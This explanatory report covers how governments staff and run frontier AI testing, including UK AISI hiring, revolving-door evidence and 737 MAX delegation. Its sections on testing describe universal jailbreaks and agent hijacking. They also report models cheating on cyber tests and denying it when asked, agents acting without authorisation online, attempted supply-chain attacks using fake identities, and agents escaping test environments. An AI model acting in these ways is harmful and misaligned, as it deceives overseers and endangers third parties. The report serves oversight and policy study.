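British law requires the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition. It also lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, allow exceptions justified by the needs of the service, and the Commission has defined ten kinds. A department must normally ask the Commission for approval each time it wants to use an exception to fill a senior post.

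In 2024 AISI told the Commission that it could not compete for people whom companies hired within a week. The two agreed to try "class approvals", which let a department get approval for several appointments of a defined type before it knows who the candidates are. AISI had to give each candidate several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission began with a few posts, raised the limit once it was satisfied with the reports, and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

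The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists AISI's most senior recruits by name, with 15 people in its return for April to September 2025. Pay Band 2 is the level of a director, who normally runs a large part of a department. Several of AISI's recruits at that level were research or software engineers. The institute had found a way to pay technical specialists like senior managers, which deals with the grading problem as well as the delay.

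All 15 had temporary appointments of 24 months, the earliest of which will end in spring 2027. The list covers only senior staff hired through the exception, and it records arrivals but not departures, so it can't show how many people AISI keeps. The main test of the exception will come when these appointments end, because staff who want to stay may then have to win an ordinary competition for a post on an ordinary salary, just when two years at AISI have made them more attractive to developers.

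Ollie Ilott, a former director of AISI, became DSIT's interim director general for AI in August 2025. Such a move helps the department a lot, because someone who has run a testing laboratory can tell when a briefing has left out the difficult part, but the laboratory loses an experienced leader.

### The American surge and the cuts that followed

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI started a "talent surge" across the US government. Agencies wanted people who could build and test models, manage AI projects, and understand the technology's legal and social effects. Brookings reports that the government's task force expected to have brought in around 250 people by summer 2024 and planned to hire 500 more by September 2025. The number of job adverts asking for AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of all technical adverts. A third of them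 used faster hiring procedures, compared with 17% for other technical jobs.

Soon after the new staff arrived, the second Trump administration began cutting the federal workforce. From February 2025 it dismissed many workers and encouraged others to resign, which reduced the workforce by about 250,000, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Agencies can easily dismiss recent hires during a probationary period that lasts up to three years. About a quarter of the AI jobs advertised since 2016 had appeared from 2024 onward, so many of the people who filled them were still on probation. The administration also closed 18F, a team that built digital services for other agencies, and lost staff who had spent years persuading cautious departments to try new technology.

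Nobody has published a count of how many of the surge's recruits remain. Brookings calls the number unclear, and job adverts are only a rough guide because one advert can fill several posts or none. The effect on later hiring is easier to see. From the start of 2025 until April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about half as many as in 2024, despite the longer period, although the two counts may not use exactly the same definition. The administration's own AI plan called for more AI specialists, and an official in the team behind the cuts complained that the government did not have enough technical talent. But the administration dismissed whoever was easiest to dismiss, and in a fast-moving field those are often the people with the most recent skills.

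In December 2025 the administration announced the US Tech Force, which aims to bring about 1,000 technologists into government for two years each, some of them from technology companies. No member can have finished a term, so there is no record yet of how many stay. Departures have continued. *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reports that the federal chief information officer went back to his former employer, a large government software contractor, after a period in which thousands of technologists had left government.

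### Short terms and secondments

Two-year terms suit people who would never choose a civil service career, and they bring in recent knowledge. But the turnover reduces a team's capacity in a way that budgets don't show. A team of 60 people on two-year terms must hire 30 every year. If each newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, a quarter of the team is learning at any time. With four-year terms, the team would hire 15 a year and an eighth of it would be learning. Brookings thinks fixed-term schemes, which also include the older Presidential Innovation Fellows and Digital Corps, are useful but need permanent staff around them.

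A specialist on secondment works for the government for a time and then returns to an employer who has kept her job open. British bodies use secondments in different ways, according to the Civil Service Commission's 2025 list. The foreign ministry took four senior academics for 24 months each, while the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, took 12 lawyers from private law firms for five to eight months. These lawyers bring knowledge of how companies argue their cases, and they return to their firms knowing how the authority's officials think. Because those firms also represent companies that the authority investigates, it has to keep each lawyer away from her own firm's clients.

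That precaution would be much harder to apply to AI. Hundreds of law firms do competition work, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they all compete with one another. An engineer on loan from one developer could not properly test her employer's model, and her employer's rivals would object if she tested theirs. She could still help build testing software or teach officials how companies train models. Universities and nonprofit laboratories are safer sources of people to judge particular models, though many of these institutions take money from developers.

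### When specialists leave for industry

Officials who know a regulated industry well are valuable to it, and many eventually go to work there, a pattern known as the revolving door. Critics fear that officials who hope for a job will go easy on the companies that might offer one. But officials may also try to impress future employers by being rigorous, and some specialists would not join the government if they could not leave later.

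The best evidence that officials favour their future employers comes from patent examiners, some of whom later join law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) compares how examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office treated the firms that later hired them with how they treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same firms. Examiners granted patents at a rate roughly 10 percentage points higher when the application came from a future employer.

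Examiners were also more generous to other firms that they might plausibly have joined, and this generosity was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. The patents they granted were of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. These results are good evidence that the hope of a job changed decisions, and they make it unlikely that the firm simply hired examiners who already liked its kind of invention.

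Research on finance, however, suggests that banks do not hire regulators as a reward for leniency. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of US bank regulators through a large set of publicly posted CVs. They found that more regulators left in places and periods of intense enforcement, and that even more people joined the regulators at those times. If banks were rewarding leniency, regulators should leave for banks mostly when enforcement is weak. They think the pattern fits a "schooling" explanation, in which strict and complicated rules make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks. They also found that more staff left during booms, and that regulators' time in the job had shortened over the years, especially among the better educated.

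In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster studied US financial firms that had hired former regulators into senior posts. They found that accounting and stock-market measures of the firms' risk fell in the quarter after the hire. They too favour the view that firms were buying expertise. The finding is weaker as evidence that the hires reduced risk, because a firm that had already decided to be more careful might hire a former regulator to help.

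The three studies don't really contradict one another. The finance research measures flows of staff across states and the risk of whole firms, and such averages could easily hide a few lenient examiners. The patent research examines individual decisions, but patent examiners have unusual freedom to do favours because one person decides most of a case and mistakes don't endanger lives. An AI tester usually works in a team and writes a report that others check. But a tester who decides not to pursue an odd result leaves even less evidence than an examiner who grants a weak patent.

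Evidence on AI officials is thin. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. Barbaccia's return to Palantir fits the same pattern, although he held a different post. The sample is small, and these officers managed the government's own use of AI, so they had few favours to offer a developer. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) lists former officials who went to the industry. The list can help spot conflicts of interest, but it can't show whether anyone on it behaved differently in office.

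### What a cooling-off rule would cost

A cooling-off rule makes officials wait before they take certain jobs. Britain applies its rule case by case. When David Knott, the Government Chief Technology Officer, left at the end of 2025 to become a consultant, DSIT attached conditions to his new work, and some of them applied while he was still in government. The United States has a stricter rule for banking. A senior examiner who has been responsible for a bank may not take a paid job there for a year after leaving.

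Tabakovic and Wollmann's results support rules of this kind, because a job an official can't take for a year is worth less to her while she is deciding a case. They also suggest that a ban on joining one company is too narrow, since examiners favoured several possible employers. But if people become regulators partly to learn skills they can sell later, as Lucca and colleagues' results suggest, a long ban will deter them, and the best educated have the most to lose. Shive and Forster's results would also count against a ban if former regulators do make firms safer.

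The small number of developers makes this choice harder for AI than for banking. An American bank examiner barred from the banks she had examined could still work at thousands of others. A tester at AISI may have examined models from every leading developer within a year, so even a rule limited to companies she had tested would bar her from most of the well-paid jobs in her field. After a 24-month appointment, a one-year ban would be unpaid and last half as long as the job itself.

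A cheaper rule would require staff to report any job talks with a developer at once, since that is when the conflict arises, and to stop work on its models that day. After leaving, they could work for a developer but not deal with their old agency on its behalf for a year or two. A full waiting period could then apply only to the few people who sign off test results, and the government could pay them during it. Six months at the top of AISI's 2025 scale would cost £72,500. These rules would not stop a tester from going easy on a company before speaking to it about a job, which is the behaviour the patent study found. Agencies can make that harder by having two people test each model separately and by keeping the raw results, so that a colleague can later check what a departing tester left out.

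## Getting access to models and testing them

To test AI models, a government needs access to them as well as skilled testers. In May 2025 AISI began examining the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work in enough detail to follow it from start to finish.

### One evaluation from start to finish

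No law required OpenAI to take part. In 2024 the American testing body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, the standards agency it belongs to, it planned to test their models and suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, AISI. OpenAI also made a voluntary agreement with AISI. The 2025 work covered ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites for a user and was released in July, and GPT-5, released in August.

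An ordinary ChatGPT user sees only an answer or a refusal. Separate monitoring models check for signs of dangerous use, and OpenAI can ban accounts that they flag. OpenAI gave AISI much more access, including unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, internal guidance on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of the models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. AISI could also read the monitors' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it decides. OpenAI turned off account bans and some other protections during the tests.

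This access saved a lot of guesswork. An outsider can see that a dangerous question got through, but not why. A tester who can read the monitor's reasoning may find that the monitor misclassified the question as schoolwork, and she can then try presenting other dangerous questions as schoolwork. If she can switch off one layer of protection, she can find out whether the next layer would have stopped the question on its own.

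AISI's team of biosecurity and AI specialists looked for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer almost any forbidden question. They wrote some attacks by hand and generated others automatically. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after each round, and AISI attacked them again. The two teams met about once a week.

By August AISI had sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led OpenAI to change the software, others to enforce the rules better or retrain the monitors. In several places, harmful material could pass in or out unchecked. Towards the end, AISI could still find universal jailbreaks, but this took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing.

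CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent in July and found two security flaws. It first thought attackers could not use them, but then it combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website they were logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

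OpenAI published its account on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, a short post published a day later, confirms the access and refers readers to the companies for the findings. NIST did the same for CAISI. The public therefore learned the results mainly from the company being tested. Officials knew how serious each weakness was and whether any remained, but outsiders could not tell from OpenAI's summary.

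Developers also decide how much evaluators can see in each test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. AISI could read the full chain of thought of the three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. This makes the comparison between the companies uneven, because a model's reasoning can reveal an intention that its actions don't.

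### What AISI's tests have found

The AI Security Institute's best-documented tests measure how well models can attack computer systems. The simplest are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at such tasks, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

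These tasks test one skill at a time, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker must complete many steps in the right order. One imitates a company network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. The average doesn't show how often a model takes over the network, since a model that always stopped at step 22 would also average 22.

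Mythos Preview became the first model to finish that range in April 2026. By December the AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a harder one, Zero Energy, and models had solved that too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no deliberately planted way in and a design that had passed a security review. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

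The result is strong evidence of what the model can do once somebody gets past its safeguards. It does not show that a customer could do the same to a real company, because AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI also can no longer use the test to measure improvement, because a better model can't score more than 12 out of 12.

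AISI keeps having to replace its tests because models improve faster than it expects. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

Test scores need checking because models can cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found cheating on cyber tasks in all five frontier models it checked, and that most of them did not admit it when asked. A model might, for example, find the answer in the testing software and never attack the target. Someone therefore has to read the records of what the model did, or use tools that help find the suspicious parts.

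A test can also make a model look weaker than it is. Models tend to do better with more computing power, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's view that policymakers could underestimate a model if they rely on low-budget tests.

### When the testers lost control

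Dangerous tests can also harm people outside the laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes cyber tests in July 2026 that gave agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters, to match the tools a real attacker would have. In 122 attempts at two challenges, the institute found 19 instances in which an agent did something unauthorised on the live internet, according to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

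In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping harmful code into software that other people rely on. It opened an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a public project to accept its code. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) stopped its riskiest cyber tests. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened control of internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing at the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The episode is embarrassing for a safety body, though AISI found and published the problem itself. It also shows that a government needs security engineers as well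 as testers before it handles models with their safeguards off.

For its next test of this behaviour, AISI used another AI model to simulate the network and the internet, so nothing the tested model did could reach a real system. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks in 29.2% of simulations, and that in some it created fake identities to get malicious code into public projects. The percentage depends on which scenarios AISI chose and how convincing they were, so it is a weak guide to how often the model would do this in ordinary use. The comparison with older models is more reliable.

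AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but did not publish the results until 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its own safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Three bodies compared

AISI has far more money for this work than its American counterpart, although most leading developers are American. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three bodies.

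| | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A "tiny" division with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, in all roles |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Computing power | Priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
| Power to demand access | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
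| Power to restrict a model | None | None | Yes, through the Commission |
| Testing record | More than 30 models tested, with separate reports on about ten | Joint tests with AISI, flaws found in ChatGPT Agent | Enforcement powers only four months old |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute (AISI) and from the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). The budget includes research grants, so AISI does not spend all of it on testing. It also shares the £1.5 billion worth of computers with other researchers. AISI has tested 30 or more models and lists far fewer reports on named models among its publications, but a general report on trends draws on two years of its results.

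ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives CAISSI's budget and puts it at about an eighth of AISI's. At the exchange rate used earlier for salaries, AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which would make CAISSI's budget closer to a ninth. CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports by August.

The Commission's staff figure is self-reported, and it is not comparable with AISI's. The AI Office also promotes AI research and industry, and its staff include many lawyers, economists and policy specialists. A fair comparison would count only the people who can test a frontier model, and AISI probably has many more of them.

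### Seventeen days without new models

Developers give AISI access to their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer withholds a model.

In September 2026 AISI missed out on new models twice. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 early in the month without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that AISI had been allowed to test Mythos 5, even though Anthropic restricted that model to selected American organisations, and that the reason for the change was unclear. The July incident,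 which involved Mythos 5, may have contributed. Afterwards Anthropic paused some outside cyber tests and AISI paused its own riskiest ones.

The second interruption came from the US government. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and affected models that both companies had launched two days before. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the purpose was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

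That aim is reasonable because a model that can find weaknesses in government computers is sensitive even among allies. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the companies presumably let the US review earlier models first, since AISI had tested several of them before release.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The suspension is usually said to have lasted 17 days, but that counts from the newspaper report of the suspension to the report of its reversal, so it probably lasted somewhat longer. AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that AISI was again receiving models with their safeguards disabled.

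The period lasted only seventeen days, but companies had already released the affected models when it began. AISI could have tested the public versions like any other customer, but it could not have studied them without safeguards or told the developers about a weakness before the public had access. Britain had little to bargain with beyond its testers' skill. That skill has some value to developers, and OpenAI had called it "critical" to the 2025 work, but two companies still complied with a request from their own government.

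### What the Commission can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to models instead of relying on developers' goodwill. If the documents it demands from a developer aren't enough, or if it suspects a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

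Fines for refusing access or breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. If the White House asked such a company to keep a model from European inspectors, the company would at least have to weigh that request against the fine.

The first serious use of these powers came after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contained and tested their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month.

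The same Next Web article mentions lawyers who think the law doesn't cover such testing. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. If an agent escapes while its developer is still training it, the developer could argue that this exemption covers the escape.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data on whether it meets the rules. An agent loose on the internet is operating in the real world, but its developer could argue that it never meant to run a trial there. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer deliberately gave the agent internet access, as OpenAI did with the agent in the Medicare breach, than if the agent broke out of a closed environment. Until a court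 decides, inspectors can't be sure what powers they have over the period in which the worst incidents have happened.

### Models that never reach the market

Testing before release also misses any model that its developer doesn't release. The model in the Medicare breach was unreleased, so even a law requiring every model to pass a government test before going on sale would not have covered it. The AI Act's preamble also excludes models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

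Developers have strong reasons to use their best models internally. On 29 November 2026, AISI wrote to Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham read the passage to a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). A developer could therefore have, for months, a model more capable than anything the public or AISI has seen. By the time an official tests it, the developer may have used it to build its successor.

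Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview shows why an early test would only partly solve this. The company introduced a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, because long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. The institute wants more weight on gradual rollout, continuous monitoring and repeated authorisation. A government could take part in these steps only if it had regular access to the developer's internal records.

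### Officials inside the companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Nonprofit assessors already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but on terms agreed with the companies. An official with a legal right to be there could read security reports as they were written. At OpenAI, such an official could have learned of the Medicare breach about a month before Australia did. But the official would have worked for the US government, so Australia would still have depended on it to pass the news on.

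American bank supervisors have kept examiners inside the largest banks for decades. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) provides the best evidence that close supervision works. It compares the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get more attention from supervisors, with banks of the same size in districts that have bigger ones. The banks that got more attention made less risky loans and had steadier results, with no loss of growth or profit. Resident examiners are one way to provide that attention, but the study did not measure their effect separately.

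Examiners on site can still miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on trades run from its London office. Dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank and had plenty of access, but too few of them were looking at the office that ran the trades. A US Senate inquiry, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), found that the supervisor had received reports of repeated breaches of the bank's own risk limits and did not follow them up. The supervisor was also slow to notice when the bank left information about the trades out of its regular reports.

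Some supervisors saw problems but did too little about them. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. A 2009 internal report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by the finance professor David Beim, described staff who were afraid to speak up and examiners who deferred to the banks.

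Resident officials would probably help more in AI than in banking at first, because governments know so little about what happens inside developers. Banks' accounts are already subject to audits and detailed reporting rules, while few outsiders learn about incidents inside a developer. The danger that officials will defer to the company would be at least as great as in banking, because there are only a few developers, their staff are impressive, and an official may hope to join them. A government could reduce this danger by moving officials to another company every year or two and by having colleagues at headquarters read the same records. The officials would also need the right to choose which records to read, or they would see mainly what the company chose to show them.

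### How many testers a government needs

A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose six developers each release four models a year, and eight testers spend four weeks on each release to examine one area of risk, such as cyberattacks. The work comes to

6 × 4 × 8 × 4 = 768 person-weeks a year

If each tester works 48 weeks a year, that takes 768 ÷ 48 = 16 full-time staff. The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions.

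| Change to the example | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Three developers, not six | 8 |
| Two weeks for each release, not four | 8 |
| Eight releases a year, not four | 32 |
| Testers spend only half their time on releases | 32 |
| 125 person-weeks for each release, not 32 | 63 |
| Five areas of risk, not one | 80 |

The figure of 125 person-weeks comes from testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. The company reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns in 2025, which is 125 weeks of 40 hours. That total is high for a single release because it covered more than one product and included repeated attempts to break the safeguards. But it suggests that eight people for four weeks is a modest allowance for thorough testing.

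AISI's 100 or so technical staff could cover five areas of risk under the original assumptions, with about 20 people to spare. If testers spent half their time building new tests and reading records, five areas would need 160 people, and AISI could cover only three. Spending that much time is plausible for cyber testing, where models solved AISI's hardest range almost as soon as it existed.

CAISI is much further from this scale. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the 16 testers needed for each area of risk would cost $4.8 million. Covering two areas would use almost all of CAISI's $10 million before it paid for any computing. Five resident officials at each of the six developers would cost another $9 million.

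Computing need not cost much by comparison. At $50 a run, making 12 attempts at the Zero Energy test for each of 24 releases a year would cost $14,400. Most runs will cost more than the quickest one, and AISI has dozens of other tests, but even a hundred times that amount would be $1.44 million a year. The people who design the tests and keep them secure will probably cost more than the computing.

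The calculation also assumes that work arrives evenly through the year. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. Testing them at the same time would have taken 24 people in one area of risk, 50% more than the yearly average. A government could keep spare staff for busy weeks, or it could ask developers to give notice and hold a release until testers were free, though developers could refuse under a voluntary arrangement.

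The total excludes several other jobs. Testers also have to examine models that developers keep for internal use, and retest models that developers change after release. They have to test freely downloadable models too, including Chinese ones such as Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI assessed together in July 2026. When an incident happens, the same people have to stop testing and investigate it. AISI's own incident occupied several of its teams for weeks.

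## Relying on outside experts and on the companies themselves

A government with too few testers can let others do part of the checking. US aviation law goes especially far by letting aircraft makers' employees approve designs on the government's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

### How the 737 MAX software passed

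The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long used private engineers to check aircraft designs. The agency used to appoint and supervise these engineers itself. In 2005 it created a programme that let companies choose and manage them instead, and Boeing joined in 2009. Boeing paid their salaries, but they had a duty to represent the FAA when they approved a design. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the programme, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

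The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the fullest account of what went wrong. The MAX had larger engines than older 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically moved part of the tail to push the nose back down. Boeing also wanted pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if such training proved necessary.

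In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. A malfunction was less than catastrophic under that assumption, so the rules did not require a backup for every part. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the simulator result, but nobody told the agency.

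In 2013 Boeing staff discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. They expected that calling it a new function would bring closer scrutiny and more training requirements, so they decided to present it as part of an existing system. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

The most important change came in 2016. The original MCAS worked only at high speed, needed signals from two different kinds of sensor, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. After test flights, Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, and stopped requiring one of the two signals. A single faulty sensor could now activate it repeatedly. The department's inspector general found in an earlier review, published in June 2020, that Boeing had sent the FAA no certification documents describing this change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but the engineers certifying the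 aircraft and the officials setting training requirements did not. In March 2016, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Meanwhile the FAA increased the number of certification plans it delegated to Boeing from 28 of 87 early in the project to 79 of 91 by November 2016. It certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017. An audit by the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, later concluded that the limits of these procedures had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

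Both crashes began with a faulty sensor that made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

FAA analysts could work out the danger within weeks once they knew what the software did, so the MAX is poor evidence that the agency lacked competent people. That knowledge had stayed with Boeing employees who had a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, and having more engineers would not have prevented that.

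The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, but a Senate Commerce Committee investigation under a Republican chairman was also harshly critical. It found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times even while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

### The case for delegation, and the 2020 reform

After the second crash, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that bringing all this work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft far better than new officials would have. And flying had become much safer under delegation. The FAA estimated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had fallen by 95% over two decades.

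That fall can't be attributed to delegation, because engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same period, and airlines began to report their own safety problems. But the record shows that a regulator can delegate a lot for decades without disaster, at least in an industry with mature standards and accidents that nobody can hide.

Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but it added rules that each respond to something that happened with MCAS. The FAA must now approve each employee a company picks for delegated work and assign them advisers at the agency, so they have someone to talk to outside the company. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the controls without the pilot. The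 FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the approval of certain critical features.

The law could not give regulators the judgement they needed to apply the rules. Gates (2021) reports in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that two months later the inspector general still saw much work to do. In January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. That was a manufacturing error rather than a design flaw, but accident investigators also criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory.

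In 2019 the FAA took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each new MAX. FAA inspectors did that work until 2025, when the agency began returning part of it to Boeing. No government could currently take over most of the checks that AI developers do themselves. Developers' safety staff also have no legal duty to a regulator, so they are in a weaker position than the Boeing employees who kept quiet.

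### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two leading American developers began admitting embedded assessors, outside evaluators whose access is similar to an employee's, or at least much closer to it than a customer's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught the causes of the Hugging Face attack by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has an interest in such work, but its argument is sound. The Medicare breach, which involved an unreleased model, supports it.

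Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

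OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and listed four organisations. Apollo and Transluce published fairly detailed terms. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

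| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Main question | How much AI speeds up AI research (first study) | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are |
| What the developer can remove | Non-public information in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
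| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they affected the conclusions, and what access OpenAI refused |

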